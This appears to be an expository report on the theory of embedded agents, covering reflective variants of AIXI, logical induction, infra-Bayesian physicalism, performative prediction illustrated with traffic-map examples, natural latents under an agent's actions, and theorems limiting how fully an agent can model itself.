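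Because the agent's actions come from a process outside the programs in its mixture, Wyeth and Hutter considered worst-case action sequences. They showed that for some of these sequences, the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. No ordinary program could produce such a sequence.

The error is that Solomonoff's mixture keeps assigning probability to there being no next observation, rather than to a wrong one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the forecasts so that the possible next observations add up to 100% fixes the problem in this environment and in every other deterministic one. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works when the environment involves chance, though they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

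Kusum's project, with Wyeth as one of her mentors, shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle always learns the repeating rule. Write the record as a string of bits in which odd positions are actions and even positions are observations. Now consider a hypothesis that says each even bit repeats the one before it, and that for odd bits simply copies the predictor's own forecasts. Without a reflective oracle this hypothesis would be too hard to compute to belong to the mixture. With one it does belong, and this gives a limit on how much better it can do than the predictor:

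ξ(s) ≥ 2^−(K + C) × ν(s) for every string s

Here ξ(s) is the probability the predictor gives to the string, ν(s) is the probability the hypothesis gives to it, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns the predictor's forecasts into the hypothesis, and C is a constant. The two make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so only the even bits can change the ratio of ξ(s) to ν(s). Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less, that ratio falls by at least half, a loss of at least one bit. If K + C is 50, this can happen at most 50 times, no matter how long the string is or what the odd bits are.

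The result also covers rules that give only a range of probabilities, for example that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 20% and 30%. Kusum proves that the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach that range under every probability law that fits the rule.

A rule that covers only some positions is a lot like an abstraction. Kusum's predictor learns such rules by referring to its own forecasts at the positions a rule doesn't cover. However, it learns every such rule that a program can express. The theorem gives shorter rules a smaller penalty but doesn't otherwise distinguish the few that people would recognize as concepts. The predictor is also enormous, because it mixes the forecasts of every program that can use the oracle.

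Meulemans and colleagues, who are mostly at Google and include Hutter, offer the most useful version for understanding an agent's own choices. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy. An agent therefore predicts what it will do as well as what it will see, and its own actions become evidence about other parts of the universe.

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player runs the same program and will match its choice, and a 50% chance that the other player tosses a coin. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.75, for an average of 2.25 points. If it defects, it expects the other to cooperate with probability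 0.25, for an average of 2 points, so it cooperates. An agent that sees no connection between its choice and the other player's would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect such connections. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs, so a preference for simple hypotheses favors the first. They prove that this preference always creates some link, in the agent's beliefs, between its own policy and the rest of the world. Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence in this way.

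To keep mutual predictions consistent, they introduce a "reflective universal inductor", which can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles and prove that one exists. The inductor considers every computable universe, so it is an idealization like AIXI, but they see a similarity to current AI systems built on large language models, which also use a single model to predict actions and observations.

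Neither framework limits what the agent can compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they call its unlimited computation a serious shortcoming because it leaves unclear how the agent would regard improving itself. Such an agent has no reason to think faster. They also discuss a more extreme proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the universe's computation. The proposal seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

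### Beliefs that improve over time

Logical induction comes closest to what Demski asked for. Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as a market price between 0 and 1 that changes from day to day. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount. If the prices failed to reflect some pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could exploit it, so over time the prices come to reflect every such pattern.

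Some of the statements are about the prices themselves, such as "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". If the price were clearly below 0.5, the statement would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 0.5, they would sell. The price therefore converges to 0.5, much as a reflective oracle has to answer the contrary program at random.

On any given day the prices can break the laws of probability. A statement and its negation might be priced at 0.6 and 0.5 until traders correct the prices. Demski called logical induction "the poster boy" for his view of agents because its guarantees are about how beliefs improve and don't require the beliefs to be right on any particular day.

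Logical induction is the most computationally realistic of these theories because an ordinary program can run it, although the known algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It meets the demand of self-inclusion for beliefs about beliefs but does less to meet the other demands. Demski wrote in 2019 that logical inductors did not yet have good properties for making decisions, and a long-run guarantee is little help to an agent that has to act today. Logical induction also has nothing like a natural latent. It assigns prices to individual statements, and nothing in it explains why some statements should summarize many others.

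### Asking which programs the universe runs

Kosoy has also objected to treating agents as outside observers. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), she and Alexander Appel first raise a practical problem with this. Physics has no privileged observer, so an agent like AIXI needs extra rules that specify which parts of the physical world produce its observations. Kosoy and Appel think these rules may take more space to write down than the laws of physics.

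They also make the agent give its own viewpoint too much importance. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black, which is a very simple event from the agent's viewpoint. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. The agent will therefore take it seriously, although covering a camera doesn't change the laws of physics.

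Kosoy and Appel instead propose an agent whose hypotheses jointly describe the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent is uncertain about the outputs as well as the physical world, since it can't run every program. It can then ask which programs the universe is running. Suppose a lamp is on if program A outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0, while program B makes no difference to anything physical. Changing A's output would change the lamp, so the universe must be running A, but it need not be running B. Kosoy and Appel call the operation that extracts this information the bridge transform.

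The agent's own source code is one of the programs. If a robot arm moves according to what that code outputs for a certain history of observations, the universe is running the code on that history. The agent finds itself in the world by working out where its code is running, so it needs no rule that points to a particular camera or arm. If someone else predicts the agent by running the same code, the agent can recognize that too.

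A single probability distribution is not enough for this, because if the agent were certain that A outputs 1, it could not consider how the lamp would look if A output something else, and the transform would count A as running in every universe. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a set of distributions, without saying how likely each one is, and judge a policy by its worst expected result across the set. The agent must also be uncertain in this way about its own future behavior, so that it can consider actions it will not take.

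Using a set of distributions also helps with size, because a set can specify some features of the world and leave others open. Kusum's partial rules do something similar with a single predictor. But the computation grows very quickly with the number of programs. Ten programs with yes-or-no outputs have 1,024 possible combinations of outputs, and the bridge transform deals with sets of these combinations, of which there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308. The 2021 theory covers only finite cases and has no proof of how fast such an agent would learn.

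The theory also imposes a strange condition on goals. An agent of this kind can't prefer that the universe run fewer programs. Suppose it cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room. Then having both experiences must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. So the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible result, although many people can imagine worse fates. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote about a year later that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

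Since values attach to programs rather than physical things, an agent can keep its goals when it changes its theory of physics. This gives one answer to Wentworth's question about a person who learns that trees are made of atoms. But someone still has to say which programs matter. An agent that wants diamonds has to care about simulations of the physics that defines diamonds, and the theory has no way to find a compact concept of a diamond in the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to supply such concepts. Kosoy expects a different kind of convergence. She conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds approach the same type of mind, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is her best guess at what it is like.

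### Concepts or self-reference

Wentworth's program takes the agent's probabilities as given and describes what information a small model of the world can keep. Reflective oracles and the universal agents built on similar ideas explain how an agent could have consistent probabilities about a world that contains it, but they assume unlimited computing power. Such an agent can predict everything at the finest level of detail, so it doesn't need summaries.

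Logical induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism are intermediate cases. They account for a reasoner's inability to work out everything, but they describe it at the level of individual statements and programs. Demski noted the gap in 2019, writing that a realistic account of a single decision would have to include both limited knowledge of the world and limited ability to reason, and that theories with good self-reference still seemed to need conveniences like reflective oracles.

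His own later work on concepts has the same gap. In *Condensation*, a post from November 2025, he promoted a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat that resembles natural latents. The theory describes how to organize information so that a mind can quickly find what is relevant to a situation. Like natural latents, it is meant to show that two agents will share many concepts if they share a few starting variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, as the follow-up post *Condensation and Relevance* explains. The theory again assumes that the agents agree about those readings. So even a leading critic of leaving self-reference out is willing to start from variables that someone else has supplied when the goal is a theory of compact concepts.

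In principle, the two programs could fit together. An agent with a reflective oracle has a joint distribution that covers its own future actions. It could look for natural latents in that distribution, and some of them might summarize its own plans. But an agent needs summaries because its compute is limited, and an agent with limited compute couldn't get this distribution from a reflective oracle.

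## What happens when an agent's map changes the thing it maps

Forecasters who have no reflective oracle still publish forecasts that people react to. In Wentworth's traffic map example, drivers fill up the route that the map shows as quiet. He also imagined a transportation official who keeps checking the map and closes roads to make it as inaccurate as possible. The motives of the drivers and the official matter less to the mapmaker than how abruptly they respond. A slightly different forecast changes a few drivers' plans, but it can make the official do the opposite of what he was about to do.

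### A forecast that is still right after people read it

Suppose the map publishes a probability q that a certain road will jam this evening. Drivers who see a high number stay away, so the actual probability of a jam is

R(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q

If the map showed no risk of a jam, the road would jam on 90% of evenings. But if the mapmaker then publishes a probability of 0.9, some drivers avoid the road and it jams on only 45% of evenings, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Publishing 0.45 brings some drivers back, and the probability rises to 0.675. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, the solution of q = 0.9 − 0.5q.

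The mapmaker can reach 0.6 without knowing the formula, by always publishing the frequency that the last forecast produced. The forecasts go 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625, 0.619 and so on. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 0.6 from the one before, and half as far away.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this result. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their framework, a function D maps each forecasting model to the distribution of data that results from using it. A performatively stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that results from its own use, so its owner has no reason to retrain it.

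They showed that retraining on the latest data converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved (as squared error is when the forecast is a single number) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the road example, the second condition holds if raising the forecast by one point changes the actual probability by less than one point, and here it changes by half a point.

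If drivers react twice as strongly, so that R(q) = 1 − q, retraining fails. A forecast of 0.9 leads to jams on 10% of evenings, a forecast of 0.1 leads to jams on 90%, and the map alternates between the two forecasts forever. A forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent, and a mapmaker who publishes the average of all the results so far would reach it on the third try, since the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5.

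Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it predicted. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a published forecast can still come true. At least one such forecast exists if the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast.

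To see why, we can plot the outcome against the forecast inside a square and draw the diagonal where the two are equal. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because the outcome is never less than 0, and it can't end above the diagonal, because the outcome is never more than 1. So if the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, more than one forecast may be self-consistent. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is 40% or lower, the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 60% or higher, the chance is 90%, and in between the chance rises steadily. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are then all self-consistent, and a newspaper that wants only to be right has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though it makes a run least likely.

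A self-consistent forecast can still be inaccurate. A common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and then square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The average squared error is 0.09 for the forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.25 for the forecast of 50%. The 50% forecast is exactly right about the event's probability, but it has the largest error of any number the newspaper could print. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that, in general, a forecaster can pass every test in a very broad class that compares forecasts with outcomes and still have the largest possible error.

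Even the well-behaved road has this problem in a mild form. The self-consistent forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. Publishing 0.575 lowers the error slightly, to 0.23875, although the road then jams on 61.25% of evenings. Understating the risk attracts more cars, which makes a jam more certain and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after its own effect is counted. They showed that stable forecasts, such as 0.6, are close to optimal ones when the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these two ways of predicting well as learning and steering.

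For a sealed box, the true probability is also the forecast with the smallest expected error, so a theory of ordinary maps can use either standard. Wentworth expected that theory to supply the rules for maps that change their territory, but for a traffic map, which affects the traffic it describes, the two standards conflict.

### When no single forecast is right

The official's response has a jump. Say he closes lanes if the published probability of a jam is below 50%, which guarantees a jam, and opens an extra lane otherwise, which guarantees a clear road. The actual probability of a jam then drops from 1 to 0 at the 50% threshold without ever equaling the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use the same response as their example of a problem that has no stable model. Retraining on the latest result produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1.

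Jumps also occur when nobody is deliberately working against the prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are more likely to graduate than students just above it.

A 50% forecast would be self-consistent if the official tossed a coin whenever he saw exactly 50%, much as a reflective oracle does in borderline cases. The official won't do this, so the mapmaker has to randomize instead, by drawing a model at random from a mixture each time. Farina and Perdomo proved that this always works, however people react. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a smaller average error on the data the mixture produces.

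Their theorem concerns regret, the difference between a learner's total error and the total error of the best single model in hindsight. If a learning method's average regret per round shrinks toward zero and each of its successive models is put to use, then a mixture that picks at random among all those models is stable to within the average regret per round. This holds because each round's data came from the model in use that round, so the learner's record over many rounds shows how the mixture would perform, apart from luck that averages out. Gradient descent is such a method when the measure of error is convex.

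The averaging mapmaker shows how this works against the official:

- The first forecast is 0, and the road jams.
- The average result so far is 1, so the second forecast is 1, and the road stays clear.
- The next forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the road jams whenever the forecast is below 1/2.

After many rounds, nearly all the forecasts are at or just below 50%, and the road jams on half the evenings. No fixed forecast would have a noticeably smaller error on that record.

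This is a weaker kind of correctness than that of the 0.6 forecast in the first example. The official reacts to the number he sees, not the lottery that produced it, so anyone who knows his rule and reads a forecast of 49.9% can be certain of a jam. The mixture is right only for readers who treat 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that randomized forecasts can always be right in this sense, but may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Here their squared error is 0.25, the same as for a coin toss, and no number the mapmaker could publish would do better.

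So Wentworth's suggestion that mapmakers should randomize is right for the official but unnecessary for a road where drivers respond gradually. It also suits his original case, because a route recommendation is all or nothing. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow the map and can take either of two roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If the map sends everyone down one road, the trip takes 30 minutes, and a driver who switched to the empty road would take about 10. If it sends a random half down each, everyone takes about 20 minutes and nobody gains by ignoring the map.

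Drivers use more than one app, and Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to several forecasters whose models jointly affect the data. Stability then means that no app could switch to a better model for the traffic that all the apps together produce. They also cover cases in which people respond to the whole history of forecasts, as drivers do when they stop trusting a map.

Randomizing also makes the search easier. A single probability can be adjusted by trial and error, but a model may have thousands of parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the problem of finding an approximately stable model in PPAD, a class that also includes finding equilibria in games. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that this problem is among the hardest in the class once people respond too strongly for ordinary retraining to work. Computer scientists generally don't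 expect such problems to have a fast general solution, but ordinary learning methods are enough to find a stable mixture.

Of the four demands on an embedded agent's model, this research addresses influence best. It also partly addresses size, since it allows models that are much too simple to describe the world exactly. But it takes the subject of the forecast as given, so it explains how to adjust a probability of congestion but not why an agent should forecast congestion rather than something else.

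### Causal arrows that only seem to be there

Wentworth has looked at how maps embedded in a system affect the choice of high-level variables and the causal arrows between them. A high-level causal model usually looks like a blurred copy of the low-level one. In a fluid, for example, molecules affect nearby molecules, and if we group them into small volumes, each volume affects its neighbors. But when a system contains maps or controllers, a simple model can have arrows that correspond to nothing at the lower level.

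In his first example, a map imitates another variable. Picture a cheap traffic map with no sensors on the road, which calculates the congestion from the hour, the weather and the calendar. Call this background information B, the actual congestion X and the map M, and suppose that B accounts for almost all the variation in X and that nobody drives by the map yet. The detailed model and the simple model are:

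Detailed: X ← B → M

Simple: B → X → M

In the simple model, the congestion on the road determines what the map shows. The model correctly predicts that a storm will cause congestion and that the map will show it. It is also right about what we can infer about the road from the map, and that editing the map has no effect on the road. It fails when something outside B, such as a crash, causes the congestion. It then predicts that the map will show the jam, but the map will show a clear road.

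Wentworth's next example adds a controller. Suppose the city uses the same calculation, C, to decide how many tow trucks to keep ready, Y:

Detailed: X ← B → C → Y

Simple: B → X → Y

The city now behaves as though it were watching the road. The simple model correctly predicts what happens in a storm and what happens if someone sends the tow trucks home, but it wrongly predicts that a crash will bring out extra trucks.

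Both simple models give the right answer every time if we translate their "set the congestion to high" as "set both the congestion and the map's or controller's estimate of it to high" in the detailed model. But this translation changes the question. Someone who wants to know what a crash will do needs to change the congestion without directly setting the estimate.

The third example is a thermostat. The everyday model has one arrow, from the dial to the temperature of the room. In a more detailed model, the dial and the latest temperature reading determine whether the heater runs. The heater, the weather and the current temperature then determine the next temperature, which the sensor reads in turn. The arrows run back and forth between the room and the heater, but always forward in time.

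The simple model correctly predicts that turning the dial will eventually change the temperature, that the dial will stay where it is if someone holds the room at a different temperature by opening the windows in January, and that the dial and the temperature will agree closely if nobody interferes. It is wrong about the first few minutes after someone turns the dial. It is also wrong if someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, because the heater switches off and the room gets cold while the dial stays put. The model has no arrow from the weather, because the heater normally cancels the weather's effect. People who had recorded only dial settings and temperatures might conclude that winter doesn't affect the room, but the room would get cold in a power cut.

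One commenter told Wentworth that he saw the thermostat model as a compressed version of the same causal structure, not a different one. Wentworth thinks a feedback controller is meant to make a system behave, at the high level, as if it had a different structure. A definition in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) avoids the dispute by first listing which variables someone might set by hand. A simple model is interventionally consistent for that list if changing the detailed system and then summarizing the result always gives the same answer as summarizing first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model. Judged by the room's final temperature, the thermostat model is consistent for a list that contains only the dial, but not for one that also includes the sensor.

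These devices matter for Wentworth's conjecture in *Cartographic Processes* that every match between a causal map and its territory comes from some combination of coarse-graining and embedded map-making. Coarse-graining merges a set of variables into one, which works when the combined causes of those variables mostly don't overlap with their combined effects. The air molecules in a room qualify because they get their energy from much the same places, the walls and each other.

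Wentworth counts a thermostat as map-making by swapping the roles that the air and the readout have in a thermometer. He treats the number on the dial as the territory and the air as the map, which the heater adjusts until it is accurate. He suggests that any control process looks like map-making if we treat the controller's target as the territory.

His *Examples of Causal Abstraction* lists cases for testing such ideas, and the simplest embedded map among them is a running total. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times and writes down the number of heads. Anyone estimating the bias can then use the total and ignore the individual tosses. The total reflects a bend made to the coin beforehand, but it becomes out of date if someone changes one of the results afterwards.

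The traffic map is a harder test for the conjecture because the forecast and the road affect each other. The forecast matches the road only at 0.6. If someone hacks the map so that it shows 0.2, the probability of a jam becomes 0.8. A self-consistent forecast therefore predicts only what will happen if the mapmaker publishes it. To predict the effects of other forecasts, the mapmaker needs the whole curve R(q). A mapmaker who reached 0.6 by trial and error knows that point and perhaps a few others on the curve. An agent that has learned to predict its surroundings while always behaving the same way is in the same position.

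### An agent that acts on the observables

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* takes the joint distribution of the observables as given, but an agent that acts on the observables changes that distribution. The example below is this report's own.

Someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on two cards, X₁ and X₂. The toss is a natural latent over the cards because we can work it out from either card (redundancy), and the cards are independent once we know it (mediation). Now an agent replaces the second card with the result of a new toss. This makes the cards independent, so the only quantity we can work out from each card alone is a constant. A constant also satisfies mediation, because the cards are already independent. The natural latent is therefore trivial, since a constant contains no information.

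An agent can also create a latent. If two cards record separate tosses, the natural latent over them is a constant. If the agent then copies the first card onto the second, the result on the first card becomes a natural latent over both.

| Cards at the start | What the agent does | Chance that the cards match | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one toss | Nothing | 100% | The toss (1 bit) |
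| Two copies of one toss | Replaces the second with a new toss | 50% | A constant (0 bits) |
| Two separate tosses | Nothing | 50% | A constant (0 bits) |
| Two separate tosses | Copies the first onto the second | 100% | The first toss (1 bit) |

The starting cards are the same in the first two rows, so the difference in the latents comes entirely from the agent's policy.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each get a pair of cards prepared in the same way, with both cards in a pair recording the same coin toss. Alice leaves her cards alone, and Bob replaces his second card. Each correctly predicts how their two cards will look at the end, but they give different probabilities for the observables. The translation theorem assumes that those probabilities are the same, so it does not apply to Alice and Bob.

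An agent that acts only occasionally causes a different problem. If it replaces the second of two matching cards one time in ten, the cards differ 5% of the time, and no exact natural latent exists. All four combinations of results are possible, so the only quantity the cards always share is a constant, which doesn't explain why they usually match. The original toss is still an approximate natural latent, but someone who sees only the second card has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the toss.

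The error grows with the amount of information on the cards. Suppose each card lists the same 1,000 tosses, and the agent replaces the whole second list one time in a hundred. Someone who sees the second card then has roughly 10 bits of uncertainty about the first, even though the agent almost always leaves the cards unchanged. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell discuss a related weakness and consider what happens when two agents' predictions agree only approximately.

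The card example does not contradict the theorems, which hold for any distribution supplied. The second card before the agent touches it and the second card afterwards are different variables. The original toss is still a natural latent over the first card and the earlier version of the second, and Alice and Bob agree about that. But an agent deciding what to do needs to summarize how things will be after it has acted.

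The same thing happens outside card games. *Natural Latents* gives the example of a system in which one quantity almost certainly stays constant over some period while everything else gets scrambled. That quantity is a natural latent between the system's initial and final states. The total energy of an insulated room is one until someone opens a window. Conversely, a thermostat can create a natural latent. In a drafty room, the temperatures at 9 a.m. and noon may be nearly unrelated, but with a working thermostat you can tell its setting from either one.

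### What a repair would take

The obvious repair is to replace the single distribution with one for each policy, much as the function D does in performative prediction. Alice and Bob would have to agree on how the cards would look if the agent left them alone, if it replaced the second one, and so on for every policy on some list. The translation theorem would then apply to each policy separately, so if Alice has a natural latent under a given policy, Bob can compute it from his own.

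This requires much more agreement than the original assumption. Two people who watch the same cards for long enough will agree on how often the cards match. But they may never see what would happen under a policy that nobody follows, and to predict that they need a causal model, as they do for the barometer and the storm. The repair also leaves them with a separate latent for each policy and no reason to treat these as one concept.

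A stricter repair would require a single latent that is natural under every policy on the list. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, Wentworth and Lorell prove that a robust latent of a mixture of distributions is also a natural latent of each distribution in the mixture. Robust means that the latent stays natural when the proportions of the mixture change. They were thinking about what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car, but the theorem would help here too. If each distribution in the mixture is the result of one policy, the agent's choice of policy can't destroy a robust latent.

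Two cards that record the same coin toss have no such latent. If the agent leaves the cards alone, the latent must have different values when both show heads and when both show tails. But if the agent replaces the second card, the latent must have the same value for all four combinations of heads and tails, including those two.

Extra copies can keep the toss redundant even when the agent changes some of them. Suppose 1,000 cards show the same toss, and the agent can rewrite at most ten. If the cards are split into two halves of 500, the majority in each half still shows the original toss whatever the agent does, so the toss remains redundant under every policy. But it might not be the whole natural latent. If the agent writes the same five new tosses on five particular cards in each half, the latent grows from one bit to six.

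This suggests that natural abstraction theory is safe for an agent that acts, as long as the information exists in many more copies than the agent can alter. The ocean's temperature and a mountain's shape meet this condition for almost any agent, but prices, reputations and traffic may not. A more powerful agent can alter more copies of anything, and humans can already change the ocean's temperature.

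Neither repair deals with the fact that an agent chooses its policy by consulting its map. The map has to describe the results of the policy the agent adopts after reading it, so the distribution must be self-consistent before anyone looks for latents in it. Suppose an agent forecasts the probability that two cards will match. If the forecast is 50% or more, the agent writes the opposite of the first card on the second, and otherwise it copies the first card. This is the official's rule again, and no forecast is right.

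Farina and Perdomo's method still gives a stable mixture, in which the agent draws its forecast at random from numbers at or just below 50% and so writes the opposite about half the time. The cards then match half the time, whatever the first one shows, so they are independent and their natural latent is a constant. But the agent is best placed to know which forecast it drew, and anyone who knows that can work out each card from the other.

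## How much of itself an agent can model

An agent that knows which forecast it has just drawn has a small self-model, a part of its map that represents the agent itself. The size of the agent's memory limits how detailed the self-model can be. Some facts about the agent depend on what it predicts about them, and more memory doesn't help it model those facts.

### Counting states

Suppose a world consists of ten switches, each on or off, and four of them are an observer's memory. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the memory has only 2⁴ = 16. The observer can't tell apart world states in which its memory is the same, so its memory divides the 1,024 states into 16 classes. Because the memory is part of the world, each class contains exactly 64 states, one for each combination of settings of the other six switches.

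So far the memory holds no information about those six switches. It gains some only if the laws of this world rule out some combinations. If the four memory switches always copy four of the outside ones, only 64 states of the world are possible, and each state of the memory is compatible with four of them. The observer then knows the state of every switch except the two it hasn't copied.

If the observer wants an exact, separate record of its own memory to consult, the record will take up all four switches and leave no room for information about the outside world. To keep both the record and a single yes-or-no fact about the weather, the observer would have to distinguish 16 × 2 = 32 cases with 16 states. An exact self-model of a real agent would need even more room, because it would also have to describe the machinery that reads and changes the agent's memory.

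Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this limit to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, as in the switch example.

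The counting argument assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. If only 16 of the 1,024 states could occur, each with a different memory state, the observer could identify them all. The argument also allows the observer to store summaries. If it needs to know only how many of the six outside switches are on, there are seven possible answers, and three memory switches are enough to store them.

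### Predictions that make themselves false

Sometimes an observer can't record a fact even though the fact fits in its memory. Suppose the observer uses its four switches to write, in binary, how many of all ten switches are on, including its own. Four switches can represent any number up to 15, so every possible total fits. But say two of the outside switches are on. If the observer writes 3, which is 0011, two of its own switches are on and the total is 4. If it writes 4, which is 0100, one of its own switches is on and the total is 3, and no other number works either.

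A better code fixes this. Six patterns have exactly two of the four memory switches on. If these stand for the totals from 2 to 7, the observer can write a correct total whenever five or fewer outside switches are on. A pattern with three memory switches on can stand for 9, the correct total when six outside switches are on.

No code helps an agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts. Suppose a woman always predicts whether she will turn left or right at the next corner, and then turns the other way. Both of the predictions she could make are false, however much she knows about herself. A friend who hears her prediction can forecast her turn perfectly, so the problem isn't a lack of information. (Reflective oracles avoid this problem only by answering at random.)

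David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a general version for any physical device that answers questions about the universe it belongs to. He considers the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, the device has a setup X, which includes the question it is answering, and a conclusion Y, which is yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x with this property:

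In every history where X = x, Y is "yes" if and only if Γ = γ

For example, a device that infers the weather at noon needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?"

Suppose Γ is the device's own conclusion. Either answer to "Is your answer yes?" is correct, but either answer to "Is your answer no?" is wrong, so no device can infer itself. The proof covers observation, prediction and memory, and it assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the device's computing power. Wolpert concluded that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future of a deterministic universe.

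The theorem doesn't stop a device from predicting its own temperature at noon, or most other facts about itself. Wolpert also proved that for any quantity that can vary, some device infers it, so a second device can get right what the first one can't. The standard for inference is very strict, because the device must be right in every history that fits its setup. A self-model that is wrong once in a million times fails, but it would be good enough for nearly any agent.

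A second theorem limits how well two devices can infer each other. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, imagines asking Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asking Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. The theorem requires that the question one device is asked doesn't restrict which questions the other can be asked.

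The same reasoning applies to one person on two days. Suppose we ask her on Monday, "Will you answer yes tomorrow?", and on Tuesday, "Did you answer no yesterday?" She can't be right both times. If her memory is reliable, her Monday answer is wrong. An agent that always remembers its past answers therefore can't always predict its future ones.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion about physical states. Aerts used a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that contradicts each attempted answer, to show that observers have some yes-or-no properties they can't observe perfectly, so no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Perfect observation means getting the right result whatever state the system is in, so a detector stuck on "yes" isn't observing anything, even though it may be right half the time.

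### One part of an agent watching another

Adding a part that monitors the rest of an agent might improve the agent's self-model, but Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that this can never make the self-model complete. They assume a finite physical system that has its own state, distinct from that of its surroundings, and that exchanges a limited number of bits with them.

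To interpret these bits, the system needs a standard of comparison that is physically present within it. Fields and colleagues argue that a part which reads and interprets more than a few bits needs more components than the number of bits it reads. So it can't determine from its own readings how many components it has, or what it would do with every possible input. It can't determine this about the other parts either, because it receives only what they pass on to it. Adding another part to supervise the supervisor wouldn't help, because that part would have the same limits.

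For classical systems, the result follows from an older theorem about black boxes. In *Building the Observer into the System*, Fields (2014) defines a black box as a system that observers know only through a finite list of its inputs and outputs. No such list fully determines what the box will do next. A diver who has stayed calm on a hundred dives has good evidence about herself, but that evidence doesn't show how she would react to every possible emergency.

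Fields and colleagues conclude that self-models can only be heuristic, and that systems can't in general test their own. The theorem behind the second conclusion is about complete descriptions, so a system may still be able to test particular beliefs about itself. Someone who believes that she always wakes before seven can look at the clock every morning and may learn within a week that she is wrong, but no number of mornings will show her how she would sleep under all possible conditions. Fields and colleagues also say that systems can have self-models, and that one part of a system can use a model of another part to influence it. But they think a system can learn such a model only with corrections from its environment.

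Some useful self-models are very crude. Fields and colleagues give the example of the immune system, which attacks whatever it recognizes as foreign and treats everything else as part of the body. This model contains almost no information about the body, but it is usually enough to fight an infection.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) model an observer as a collection of classical particles whose physical state is its record of what it has learned. They prove that such an observer may be able to read its entire state and still learn at most half of another system's variables. This limit applies if the observer starts with only partial information about its instruments and its measurements must give the same result when repeated.

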